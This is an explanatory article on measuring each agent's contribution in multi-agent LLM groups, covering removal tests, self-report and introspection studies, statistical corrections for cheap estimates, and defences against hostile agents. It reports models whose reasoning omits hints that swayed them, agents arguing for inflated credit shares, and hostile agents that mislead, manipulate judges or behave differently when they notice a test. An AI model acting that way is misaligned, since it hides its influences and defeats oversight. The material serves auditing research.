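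Forecasts were scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups of questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because training data cover elections heavily.

Even if the later questions were harder, that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On questions settled in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training ended earlier, scored 0.204. Their scores were similar, at 0.23 and 0.21, on questions whose outcomes neither could know.

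Models trained to reason were worse at pretending than the other models, with a remaining gap of 0.086 against 0.064. Their gap was still larger when all the models wrote out their reasoning. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' written arguments didn't mention anything after the cutoff. An auditor therefore can't confirm that Bob ignored David by checking that Bob's new reasoning never mentions David.

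Models also struggle to play a less knowledgeable character. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real fifth-graders answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4, told to answer as a fifth-grader, got 97.4%, and the newer Gemini-3.7-Flash got 98.5%.

### Letting the model run itself again

Christian and Mazor addressed this by giving the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. A model could remove race and gender from a scenario, submit the rest and read the copy's answer. The copy can't be influenced by details it never receives, so the model gets the result of a real re-run instead of having to pretend it doesn't know them.

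The models often didn't use the tool. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 called it in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. When asked what they would have decided without that information, GPT-4.1 called it in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. GPT-4.1 never named a race or gender in its calls, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of calls under the first instruction and 18% under the second. Some calls also left out the question, as if the copy could see the conversation. When the researchers gave the models the answer to a correctly redacted prompt, the models mostly adopted it.

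In a debate, this amounts to message deletion done by the agent itself. The developer already knows which messages David wrote, and a simple program can remove them more reliably than Bob can.

### Predicting one's own answer

Instead of pretending, a developer could ask Bob for a prediction. Most studies of this ability reverse the task: they ask a model to answer a question, then to edit the question so that its answer would change. The researchers then submit the edited question in a new conversation and call the edit valid if the answer changes as intended.

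*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. The models had to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, such as age and education, so the researchers could test each model on every combination and find exactly where its answer changed.

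When asked for a change that would flip their answer, the models nearly always succeeded, but mostly by changing far too much. To push a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. Such a large change doesn't show the point at which o3's answer flips. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually made changes too small to flip the answer. On the income task, the share of valid changes fell from 97% to 36% on average, and across all tasks the models found the smallest change in only 15% of cases.

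Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the invalid changes. They reworded the income prompt 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its invalid changes failed under every version, so an unstable decision boundary wasn't the main cause. The reasoning models could also compare distances almost perfectly. But when the researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning records, they found no attempt to predict its own answers, and it wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised the share of valid changes only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

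Finding a small change that flips an answer is harder than predicting the effect of a given change, so these failure rates probably overstate how often models would mispredict the effect of a removal. In David's case, the change is given, and Bob only has to predict the result. Mayne and colleagues noted that DeepSeek-R1 made such predictions along the way and often got them wrong, but they didn't measure how often.

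### Why the check needs a new conversation

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) ran a similar test on seven open models and six datasets. In one problem, Llama 3.1 70B correctly gave the final weight of a box of sweets as 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it raised the first weight from two pounds to three. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but Llama answered 26 in a new conversation.

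On such grade-school maths problems, between 0% and 13% of the revisions produced the intended answer. These low rates may reflect arithmetic errors as well as poor self-knowledge, because the prompts asked for an answer without any working.

On the maths problems, models were much more likely to give the intended new answer when asked the revised question in the same conversation, with that answer and their earlier one still visible. Validity rose from 0% to 86% for Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and from 13% to 61% for Llama 3.3 70B. This result is more useful for debates, but in other tasks the earlier conversation sometimes lowered validity, so its effect isn't predictable.

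Suppose Bob predicts that he would have answered 1/8 without David. If the developer then tells him in the same conversation to disregard David, and he answers 1/8, that is only weak evidence that his prediction was right, because he may just be staying consistent with it.

### Larger models write better examples

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models and found that larger ones were much better at editing a text to flip their own answer. The models first classified film reviews as positive or negative, or judged whether one statement followed from another. On film reviews, the share of successful edits rose from 4% for the smallest Llama to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points.

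The larger models mostly did better than the smaller ones in Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results, although they write that the smaller ones tended to do better. Under their basic prompt, the larger model of the pair had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons and lower validity in five.

The trend is doubtful evidence of growing self-knowledge. Anyone who understands a negative review can rewrite it as a positive one, and nearly every competent classifier will label the new version positive. To show self-knowledge, one would need to compare a model's edits with edits that another model wrote for it. Mayne and colleagues asked for something more specific to each model and found no clear relationship with general ability.

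Asking for reasons first didn't help much. In one condition tested by Kalyvas and colleagues, the model listed the words responsible for its answer and then changed only those. These edits more closely matched the evidence people had marked. The researchers conclude that the edits were less faithful to the model's behaviour, but averaged over all 20 combinations of model and task, they flipped the answer 63% of the time, compared with 62% under the basic prompt.

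Older work tested directly whether models can predict their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to do this and found that they did it better than a second model trained on the same behaviour, which suggests that they had some private access to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models with different training may simply differ in what they find easy to predict. This dispute matters less for estimating a removal effect, because the developer needs an accurate prediction, however the model arrives at it. But if Bob has no special access to its own workings, it is another judge reading the transcript, with the weaknesses described above.

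### Saying afterwards what mattered

Researchers usually test a model's explanations by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its explanation mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one hint reports a Stanford professor's opinion and another places the supposed answer in a block of data attached to the question. Anthropic researchers used such hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Thought Branches* (2025) summarizes that work as showing that a hint can shift a model's answers even when the model's written reasoning never mentions the hint.

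Reasoning models write a working section, which is often hidden from users, and an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Working mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Working doesn't | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The working mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, while the answer mentioned it in only 33%. This is a reason for auditors to save the working, because keeping only the answer loses most of the evidence. But the study identified mentions by searching for key words, so a model that dismissed the hint and then followed it anyway would count as having mentioned it.

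These figures cover only cases in which the hint had an effect, so they measure how often models fail to mention a real influence. An auditor also needs to know how often models credit something that made no difference. For example, Bob might have reached the same answer without Alex, even if he says that Alex persuaded him. The figures don't capture this kind of error, which may be more common than omission in debates because agents have little reason to hide agreement and the prompt invites them to discuss each other's answers.

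A model's written reasoning does influence its answer, at least when someone tampers with it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a thought into the model's reasoning that spoke against including a particular item in its answer. They generated 100 answers to each question with and without the thought. The more plausible thoughts typically reduced how often the item appeared by 60 percentage points in DeepSeek-R1's answers and by 95 in Qwen3-235B's. The models didn't volunteer the inserted thought as the reason. The drop is compatible with Batra and colleagues' finding that debaters often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning, because text that has little effect in a normal run can still change the answer when someone alters it.

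Self-reports can also be affected by wording that should be irrelevant. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) had models rate how unpleasant a task was and offered them a tool whose description mentioned relieving strain. Gemini and Grok rated the task as less unpleasant after using the tool, and an instruction to treat the description's language as cosmetic made no significant difference. Claude Opus 4.5 responded to that instruction by never using the tool, so its ratings couldn't show whether it had ignored the description. If models' ratings of other agents are affected in the same way, an agent could get more credit because it was introduced as the group's expert.

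### Evidence that models can report on themselves

The main evidence that models can introspect comes from experiments that alter their internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The model sometimes noticed and named the concept, but not reliably. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation from the model, because the experimenter knows what was inserted and the prompt doesn't reveal it.

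Researchers disagree about how much this shows. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work on both sides. Fornasiere and colleagues found that models recognise random noise added to their internal activity. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the ability is "content-agnostic", meaning that a model may detect a disturbance without identifying its content. Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained small models to introspect, so the ability may depend on training as much as on size.

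Noticing a disturbance is not enough for Bob to know what he would have answered without David. He would also have to work out how each later step would have gone differently. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training provides no incentive to learn this, because it never rewards a model for correctly predicting its own behaviour in another conversation.

A developer could add such a reward. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) runs a model on the same question with and without a cue that suggests an answer. It then records whether the model followed the cue, gave the same answer regardless, or moved away from the suggested answer. If the cue made no difference, for example, a rewritten version of the reasoning states this and continues to the answer the model gives anyway. The same procedure could work for debates, with another agent's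 messages as the cue. Producing the training examples would require many runs with those messages actually deleted, so the procedure would be worthwhile only for a group that a developer intends to audit often.

### Agents that divide the credit

Some systems ask agents how much they contributed. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has self-interested agents negotiate before a task and divide the reward afterwards. Each agent estimates the group's result without itself, calculates what it calls its Shapley value, and uses this to argue for a share.

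The formula they give for this step isn't a Shapley value. Instead of measuring the agent's effect separately in each coalition, it uses the same difference every time, the full group's reward minus the reward without agent $i$. Since the weights add up to 1,

$$\sum_{C} w(C)\,\big[R(N)-R(N\setminus\{i\})\big]=R(N)-R(N\setminus\{i\}),$$

which is just leave-one-out with the sign reversed. The agent also has to estimate $R(N\setminus\{i\})$ from a record of events in which it took part.

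In the simplest of the three tests, one agent gives up 1 point to pull a lever and the other gains 10 by walking through a door. Neither can succeed alone, so each deserves half of the net gain, or 4.5 points. The rules of the game determine what would happen if either agent were absent, so no re-run is necessary.

The second test is a game in which four heroes fight a boss. They can attack, heal a teammate, or taunt the boss so that it attacks them instead. Hua and colleagues compare the shares the agents agreed on with "expected" shares. Based on the published scores, the expected shares at the first two difficulty levels match, to within rounding, each hero's share of the team's points (damage, healing and blocked damage) in each game, averaged over three games. The reference is therefore a tally of points, and it was easy to match because the agents cited these same numbers when they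 negotiated. Across the three difficulty levels, the agreed shares missed the tally by 1.0 percentage point on average, while giving every hero 25% would have missed it by 2.0.

The points a hero scores can differ greatly from the effect of removing that hero. At the hardest level, the boss has 3,000 health points, an attack takes away 100 to 150 on average, and the heroes have ten turns. Three heroes would need 20 to 30 of their 30 actions just to attack. In each recorded game, the four heroes taunted eight times and usually healed as well. Three heroes might well have lost, and if so, removing any one of the four would have eliminated the team's whole reward, however many points that hero had scored.

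In the third test, six agents in ChatDev, a simulated software company, divided the credit for two small programs. The reference was a project-management measure that counts lines of code, approved decisions, documents and bug fixes. For a body-mass calculator, the Chief Technology Officer received 25%, although its share under the measure was at most 11.7%. For a drawing program, the Chief Executive first asked for 20% and settled for 5%. The Programmer asked for as much as 40%, arguing "Without me, no app exists", and got 35%, but nobody tested whether the app could have been made without it.

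In the abstract of the conference version of *Shapley-Coop*, Hua and colleagues claim that the method accurately reflects individual contributions. They report no run of the heroes or the software company with a member removed, so the claim is untested for removal effects. *Agent That Matters* showed with MetaGPT that this check was feasible for software groups.

### Which self-reports have passed a test

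Models have the best record when they edit an input to change their own answer. On simple classification tasks, about nine in ten of large models' edits work, and a single call in a new conversation can check each one. A model's mention of a hint in its written reasoning also has some support as evidence of influence, because researchers first established that the hint had changed the answer. Such a mention is worth following up, but a model's failure to mention a message is weak evidence that the message had no effect.

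When models are asked to ignore part of a prompt, their answers have mostly failed to match the ones they give when that part is actually missing. Their claims about the smallest change that would alter an answer have also mostly been wrong. As described earlier, IntrospecLOO reliably matched exact removal only on the direction of large effects.

Statements such as "Alex convinced me" or "I deserve 35%" are plausible, but none of these studies compared them with a run without Alex, or without the agent asking for 35%.

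## Checking an estimate and acting on it

A developer who can run exact removals on only some of the questions can choose those questions at random and use the results to check an estimate that takes less compute. If the estimate is close to the exact results, the developer can also use them to correct its average error. Otherwise, the developer drops the estimate and still has the exact results.

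### From the decision to the test

The developer first writes down the decision, because it determines what to change in the test. To decide whether to drop an agent, the developer removes it. To decide whether a smaller model could take over its role, the developer puts that particular model in the role. To decide whether to rewrite a prompt, the developer tests the rewritten version. The choice of substitute matters because a weak one can act like a removal. When Lu and colleagues substituted Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, the replaced agents took almost no useful actions, so the test revealed little about how any other substitute would perform. The developer also chooses the score, the fallback for a missing agent, and the smallest effect that would change the decision before running the test.

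The developer then runs the full group on all the questions, makes the estimate for each, and runs exact removal on a random subset. The subset has to be random because auditing only the questions on which the estimate looks odd would measure its error on those questions rather than across the whole set. Rewording the estimator's prompt after seeing the exact results would also spoil the check, unless the developer then draws new questions.

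The next step is a question-by-question comparison. The correction is still necessary even when agreement is very good. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated experiments in which researchers run significance tests directly on a judge model's scores. These tests produced too many false positives, and for many numerical measures of agreement with human raters, the risk of false positives was highest where agreement counted as "almost perfect".

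After changing the group, the developer should test it on new questions. Even if none of five agents has any effect, the removal that looks best will appear to help by two or three points on average when each measured effect has a standard error of 2.7 points.

All of this concerns average effects, not single decisions.

### Which estimator to try

| What the developer has | Type of group | Estimator | Price relative to exact removal |
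|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers on record | Agents that vote without reading each other | Recount without the agent | Nothing |
| Transcripts only | One role that no other agent can fill, separate workspaces | Judge prediction, for a shortlist | 0.3% to 5% |
| Saved conversations, and agents that can answer another prompt | Workers reporting to one final agent | Instructed disregard | 32% |
| Saved conversations with editable text | Chains, or workers reporting to one final agent | Message deletion, repeating the last step | 38% to 46% |
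| First answers, and agents that can run again | Ordinary debates | One new exchange without the agent | 37% |
| Probability of a given response | One model reading many documents | AttriBoT | Very low with a small proxy model |
| The whole system, including its tools | Long debates, groups with an orchestrator, groups with a possibly hostile member | Exact removal | 100% |

The prices for the judge come from Lu and colleagues' four benchmarks, and the prices for the three debate methods come from the earlier example of four agents with cached prompts.

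If the agents never read each other's messages (the first row), recounting the votes gives the exact effect for the recorded runs, both for single removals and for every coalition.

### Correcting the average

The correction comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, who wanted to combine a few trusted measurements with many predictions from a model. Let $f$ be the cheap estimate for a question and $y$ the exact result. The corrected average is

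$$\hat\theta=\bar f_{\text{all}}+\big(\bar y_{\text{audit}}-\bar f_{\text{audit}}\big).$$

The formula uses the audited questions to calculate how far the quick estimate $f$ is off on average, then adds that difference to the average of $f$ over all the questions. The result has no systematic error, however inaccurate $f$ is, as long as the audited questions are chosen at random and the developer didn't fit $f$ to them.

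Here is a constructed example. A cheap estimate on 1,000 questions puts the effect of removing an agent at −2 points. The developer runs exact removal on 100 of these questions and finds an effect of −8 points, where the cheap estimate gives −3. The cheap estimate is therefore 5 points too high on the audited questions, and the corrected effect is

$$-2+\big(-8-(-3)\big)=-7\text{ points}.$$

The standard errors need more detail. Suppose that, on the 100 audited questions, exact removal turns 14 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. The cheap estimate reports 17 losses and 14 gains. Both use the same recorded answers from the full group. With each question counted as −1, 0 or +1, the variance of the exact effect is $0.20-0.08^2=0.1936$, so the 100 exact runs alone have a standard error of

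$$\sqrt{0.1936/100}=0.044,$$

or 4.4 points. Their 95% interval runs from −16.6 to +0.6.

The uncorrected estimate has a standard error of only 1.8 points if it shows changes at the same rate on all 1,000 questions. Its interval, from −5.4 to +1.4, is much narrower but excludes the corrected value of −7. Adding more questions would narrow the interval further without removing the bias.

### When the correction adds noise

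Angelopoulos and colleagues give a standard error for two separate sets of questions. If the $n$ audited questions are instead a random part of all $N$, the variance of the corrected effect works out as

$$\Big(1-\frac nN\Big)\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f-y)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y)}{N}.$$

This is smaller than the variance of the exact runs alone, $\operatorname{Var}(y)/n$, only if $f-y$ varies less than $y$ does. An estimate can be right on most questions and still fail this condition. For example, an estimate that always predicts no change is wrong only on the 20 questions that removal changes, and correcting it gives the same −8 as the exact runs. An estimate that differs from exact removal on more than about 20 of the 100 questions is therefore noisier after correction than the exact runs alone.

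The remedy is to give the cheap estimate less weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply its contribution by a number $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar y_{\text{audit}}+\lambda\big(\bar f_{\text{all}}-\bar f_{\text{audit}}\big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

Their formula for $\lambda$ has an extra factor because their two sets of questions don't overlap. With $\lambda=1$ this is the original correction, and with $\lambda=0$ the quick estimate has no effect. In the example, the difference in brackets is +1 point, so the result is $-8+\lambda$.

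*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) shows that, for large samples, the variance of the tuned estimate is $1-(1-n/N)\rho^2$ times the variance from the exact runs alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $f$ and $y$ across questions. The table applies this formula to the example, varying only how often the approximate and exact outcomes differ.

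| Differing outcomes, of 100 | Untuned standard error | $\rho^2$ | $\lambda$ | Tuned effect | Tuned standard error | Exact runs with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.9 | 0.53 | 0.57 | −7.4 | 3.2 | 190 |
| 25 | 4.9 | 0.27 | 0.41 | −7.6 | 3.8 | 132 |
| 35 | 5.8 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −7.7 | 4.2 | 110 |
| 45 | 6.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −7.9 | 4.4 | 101 |

With 35 or 45 differing outcomes, the untuned correction is clearly worse than the 4.4 points from exact runs alone. Such rates occur, for example, with the judges on PlanCraft. Tuning prevents this, but the approximate estimate then contributes almost nothing.

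By Arawjo's rules of thumb, a judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The developer would therefore keep the estimate in the first row and discard those in the last two. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 labelled items.

The claim in *PPI++* that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals" holds only for large audits. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the developer has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same few audited questions, which adds noise. For normally distributed data, they show that the tuned correction beats the exact runs alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.10 for $n = 100$ audited questions and 0.24 for $n = 20$. The last row of the table has a correlation of 0.11, so its tiny gain could easily vanish in practice.

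Mani and colleagues also found that using the same questions to choose $\lambda$ and to calculate the error tends to make the interval too narrow. The developer can avoid this by splitting the audit in half, using each half to choose $\lambda$ for the other, and averaging the two results. With 100 questions, this raises the required correlation to 0.14.

One can also correct a judge's scores using its error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes it recognises, and its specificity, the share of real failures it recognises. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a reduced group that really solves 30% of the tasks gets a predicted score of $0.9\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=48\%$, and reversing this calculation recovers the 30%. The reversal divides by 0.6, so it also enlarges any random error in the predicted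 score. Each removal needs its own error rates, because a judge may make more mistakes when certain agents are missing. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this approach with the prediction-powered one and derive conditions under which the latter has the smaller variance in large samples.

### Whether to buy more exact runs instead

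Arawjo's thresholds are for audits in which the trusted labels come from people and are scarce. A developer testing a group of agents can usually pay for additional exact runs.

In the earlier debate example, instructed disregard cost 6.4 cents per question and exact removal cost 19.9 cents. Using instructed disregard on 1,000 questions costs $64, enough for about 320 more exact removals. With 420 exact runs instead of 100, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, compared with 3.2 points in the best row of the table for the same total cost.

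More generally, let $r$ be the price of the cheap estimate divided by the price of exact removal. If the full group's runs are already on record and the developer can choose how many questions to use for each method, the tuned correction beats spending everything on exact removal only if

$$\rho^2>\frac{4r}{(1+r)^2}.$$

For instructed disregard, $r$ is 0.32 and $\rho^2$ must exceed about 0.74. Cui and colleagues published no results for individual questions, so we don't know whether their method comes close. For judge prediction, the threshold is about 0.17 at WorkBench prices and 0.06 at PlanCraft prices. The correction therefore suits a very cheap estimate of moderate quality better than a fairly good one that costs a third as much as an exact run. Instructed disregard makes more sense when something other than money limits the number of exact runs, such as having to restore a database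 by hand after each one.

A developer can also choose the size of the audit in advance. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of trusted measurements needed when the number of predictions is fixed. In the constructed example, a developer needs about 310 exact runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of −7 points, or about 175 if they also have 1,000 estimates as good as those in the first row.

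### Removing the agent with the best score

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of removing the agent with the best score on new tasks. Success stayed the same or rose in 12 of 16 cases when the scores came from exact removal, but fell in 11 of 16 when they came from a judge. A fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 16 about 4% of the time. But unchanged results count in favour of removal, and the 16 cases share agents and tasks, so this is only moderate evidence that the exact ranking works.

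On WorkBench, removing one agent raised average success by 3.5 points and reduced token use by 26.5%, but on BrowseComp-Plus it lowered success by 1 to 4 points in the three layouts where agents communicate. In the repeat with other models, removing the top-ranked agent raised success in 83% of settings.

Removing more agents, further down the ranking, cut token use by 60% to 89% but lowered success on WorkBench by 10 to 24 points. The drop is expected because leave-one-out scores measure the effect of removing one agent from the full group. Once one of two duplicate email agents is removed, the other is no longer redundant. A developer should therefore remove one agent and measure again before considering a second.

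### Rewriting prompts and replacing models

Xia and colleagues' HiveMind uses removal-based Shapley values to choose which agents' prompts to rewrite. Lu and colleagues compared this method with scoring the prompt changes themselves. They first had an automatic optimiser rewrite every agent's prompt, using 100 separate tasks. They then measured how much each new prompt changed the group's success when the other agents kept their old ones.

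Giving a new prompt to the agent with the highest prompt score produced an average success rate of 48.0%, compared with 44.2% for the agent chosen by removal score. Shapley values for the prompt changes did slightly better, at 49.1%, but leave-one-out scores took 79% fewer tokens to calculate. The difference between prompt and removal scores was largest on WorkBench, where a new prompt raised success by 11 points when given to the agent chosen by prompt score and by 4 points when given to the agent chosen by removal score. On BrowseComp-Plus, the difference was small and inconsistent.

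This advantage is somewhat expected, because the prompt scores come from testing the same prompts that the developer might deploy. The developer therefore has to produce all the new prompts before choosing among them, but using only some of them can work as well as using them all, or better. On PlanCraft, new prompts for three agents gave a success rate 2.7 points higher than new prompts for every agent and used 25% fewer tokens. On LiveCodeBench, two new prompts did about as well as four. The new prompts were often longer, with examples and extra checks, so even those that don't improve results increase the running cost.

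In the medical group, replacing the models of the three agents that seemed to lower the ethics score raised it by 4 points. Removing three agents, chosen by ranking their removal scores, lowered it by 4.6 points. The agents' models may have caused the problem, but the group still needed agents in those roles.

### Groups with an unreliable or hostile member

When a member may be giving bad answers on purpose, a developer may want to reduce its influence while the group keeps working. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, do this by keeping a running score for each agent. Every agent starts at a default such as 0.5. After each question, the system gives the group's answer a reward $r$ between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's contribution $s_i$ to that answer. It then updates agent $i$'s credibility $c_i$ by

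$$c_i\leftarrow c_i\,(1+\eta\, s_i\, r),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.2, the answer is completely wrong, and one agent contributed 60% of it and another 10%. Their scores fall from 0.5 to 0.44 and 0.49. After ten such questions they are about 0.14 and 0.41. The next answer gives more weight to the credible agents, either through a weighted average or through a coordinator model that sees the scores.

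If the agents don't communicate, the system calculates their contributions as Shapley values from the recorded answers. If they do communicate, calculating Shapley values would require running every coalition again, so a judge model reads the discussion and estimates each agent's contribution instead. The agents never see the scores, which makes the scores harder to game.

The main tests had five agents, three of them told to introduce subtle errors. With Qwen2.5-7B, adding credibility scores to the coordinator raised accuracy on grade-school maths from 65% to 75.5%. Ebrahimi and colleagues report consistent gains of 6 to 30 points, but their detailed results range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51.

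A simple majority vote did better on the maths problems, even though most of the agents were hostile. The hostile agents had only been instructed to mislead, and the honest ones sometimes persuaded them of the right answer. An agent trained to deceive might be harder to persuade. On multiple-choice maths and statistics questions, credibility scoring was the best method and kept accuracy near 31% with one to four hostile agents, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

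The method also depends heavily on its judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 as the judge reduced Qwen's accuracy on the maths problems by 54%. On 50 programming tasks, a single honest agent scored 32% before discussion, while the group with credibility scoring scored 12% to 16% after discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that a judge good enough to fix this might do better answering the questions itself.

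Credibility scores track which agents contributed to past answers, but they don't measure an agent's removal effect, which is how the group's answer would have changed without it. A developer can use the scores to limit the damage while investigating, but the investigation needs a removal test.

Methods that rely on the agents' cooperation are weakest when one of the agents may be hostile. Instructed disregard works only if the remaining agents honestly try to ignore a colleague, and the hostile agent may be among them. It could change its answer to make an innocent colleague look harmful, or keep repeating an accomplice's argument. A hostile agent can manipulate peer ratings and explanations in the same way. If only the agent under test is hostile, the others may be willing to ignore it but already have its claims in their notes. Even an outside judge reads text that the hostile agent wrote,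 perhaps to influence the judge.

Exact removal doesn't require the removed agent to cooperate, and it also removes whatever the other agents adopted from it. But removing one agent at a time can miss accomplices, just as it misses redundant voters, so the developer has to remove suspected accomplices together or test larger subsets. The remaining agents could also behave better if they notice a test. It helps to choose the audited questions only after the group has answered them, and to run the smaller group with prompts that look like those in ordinary use.
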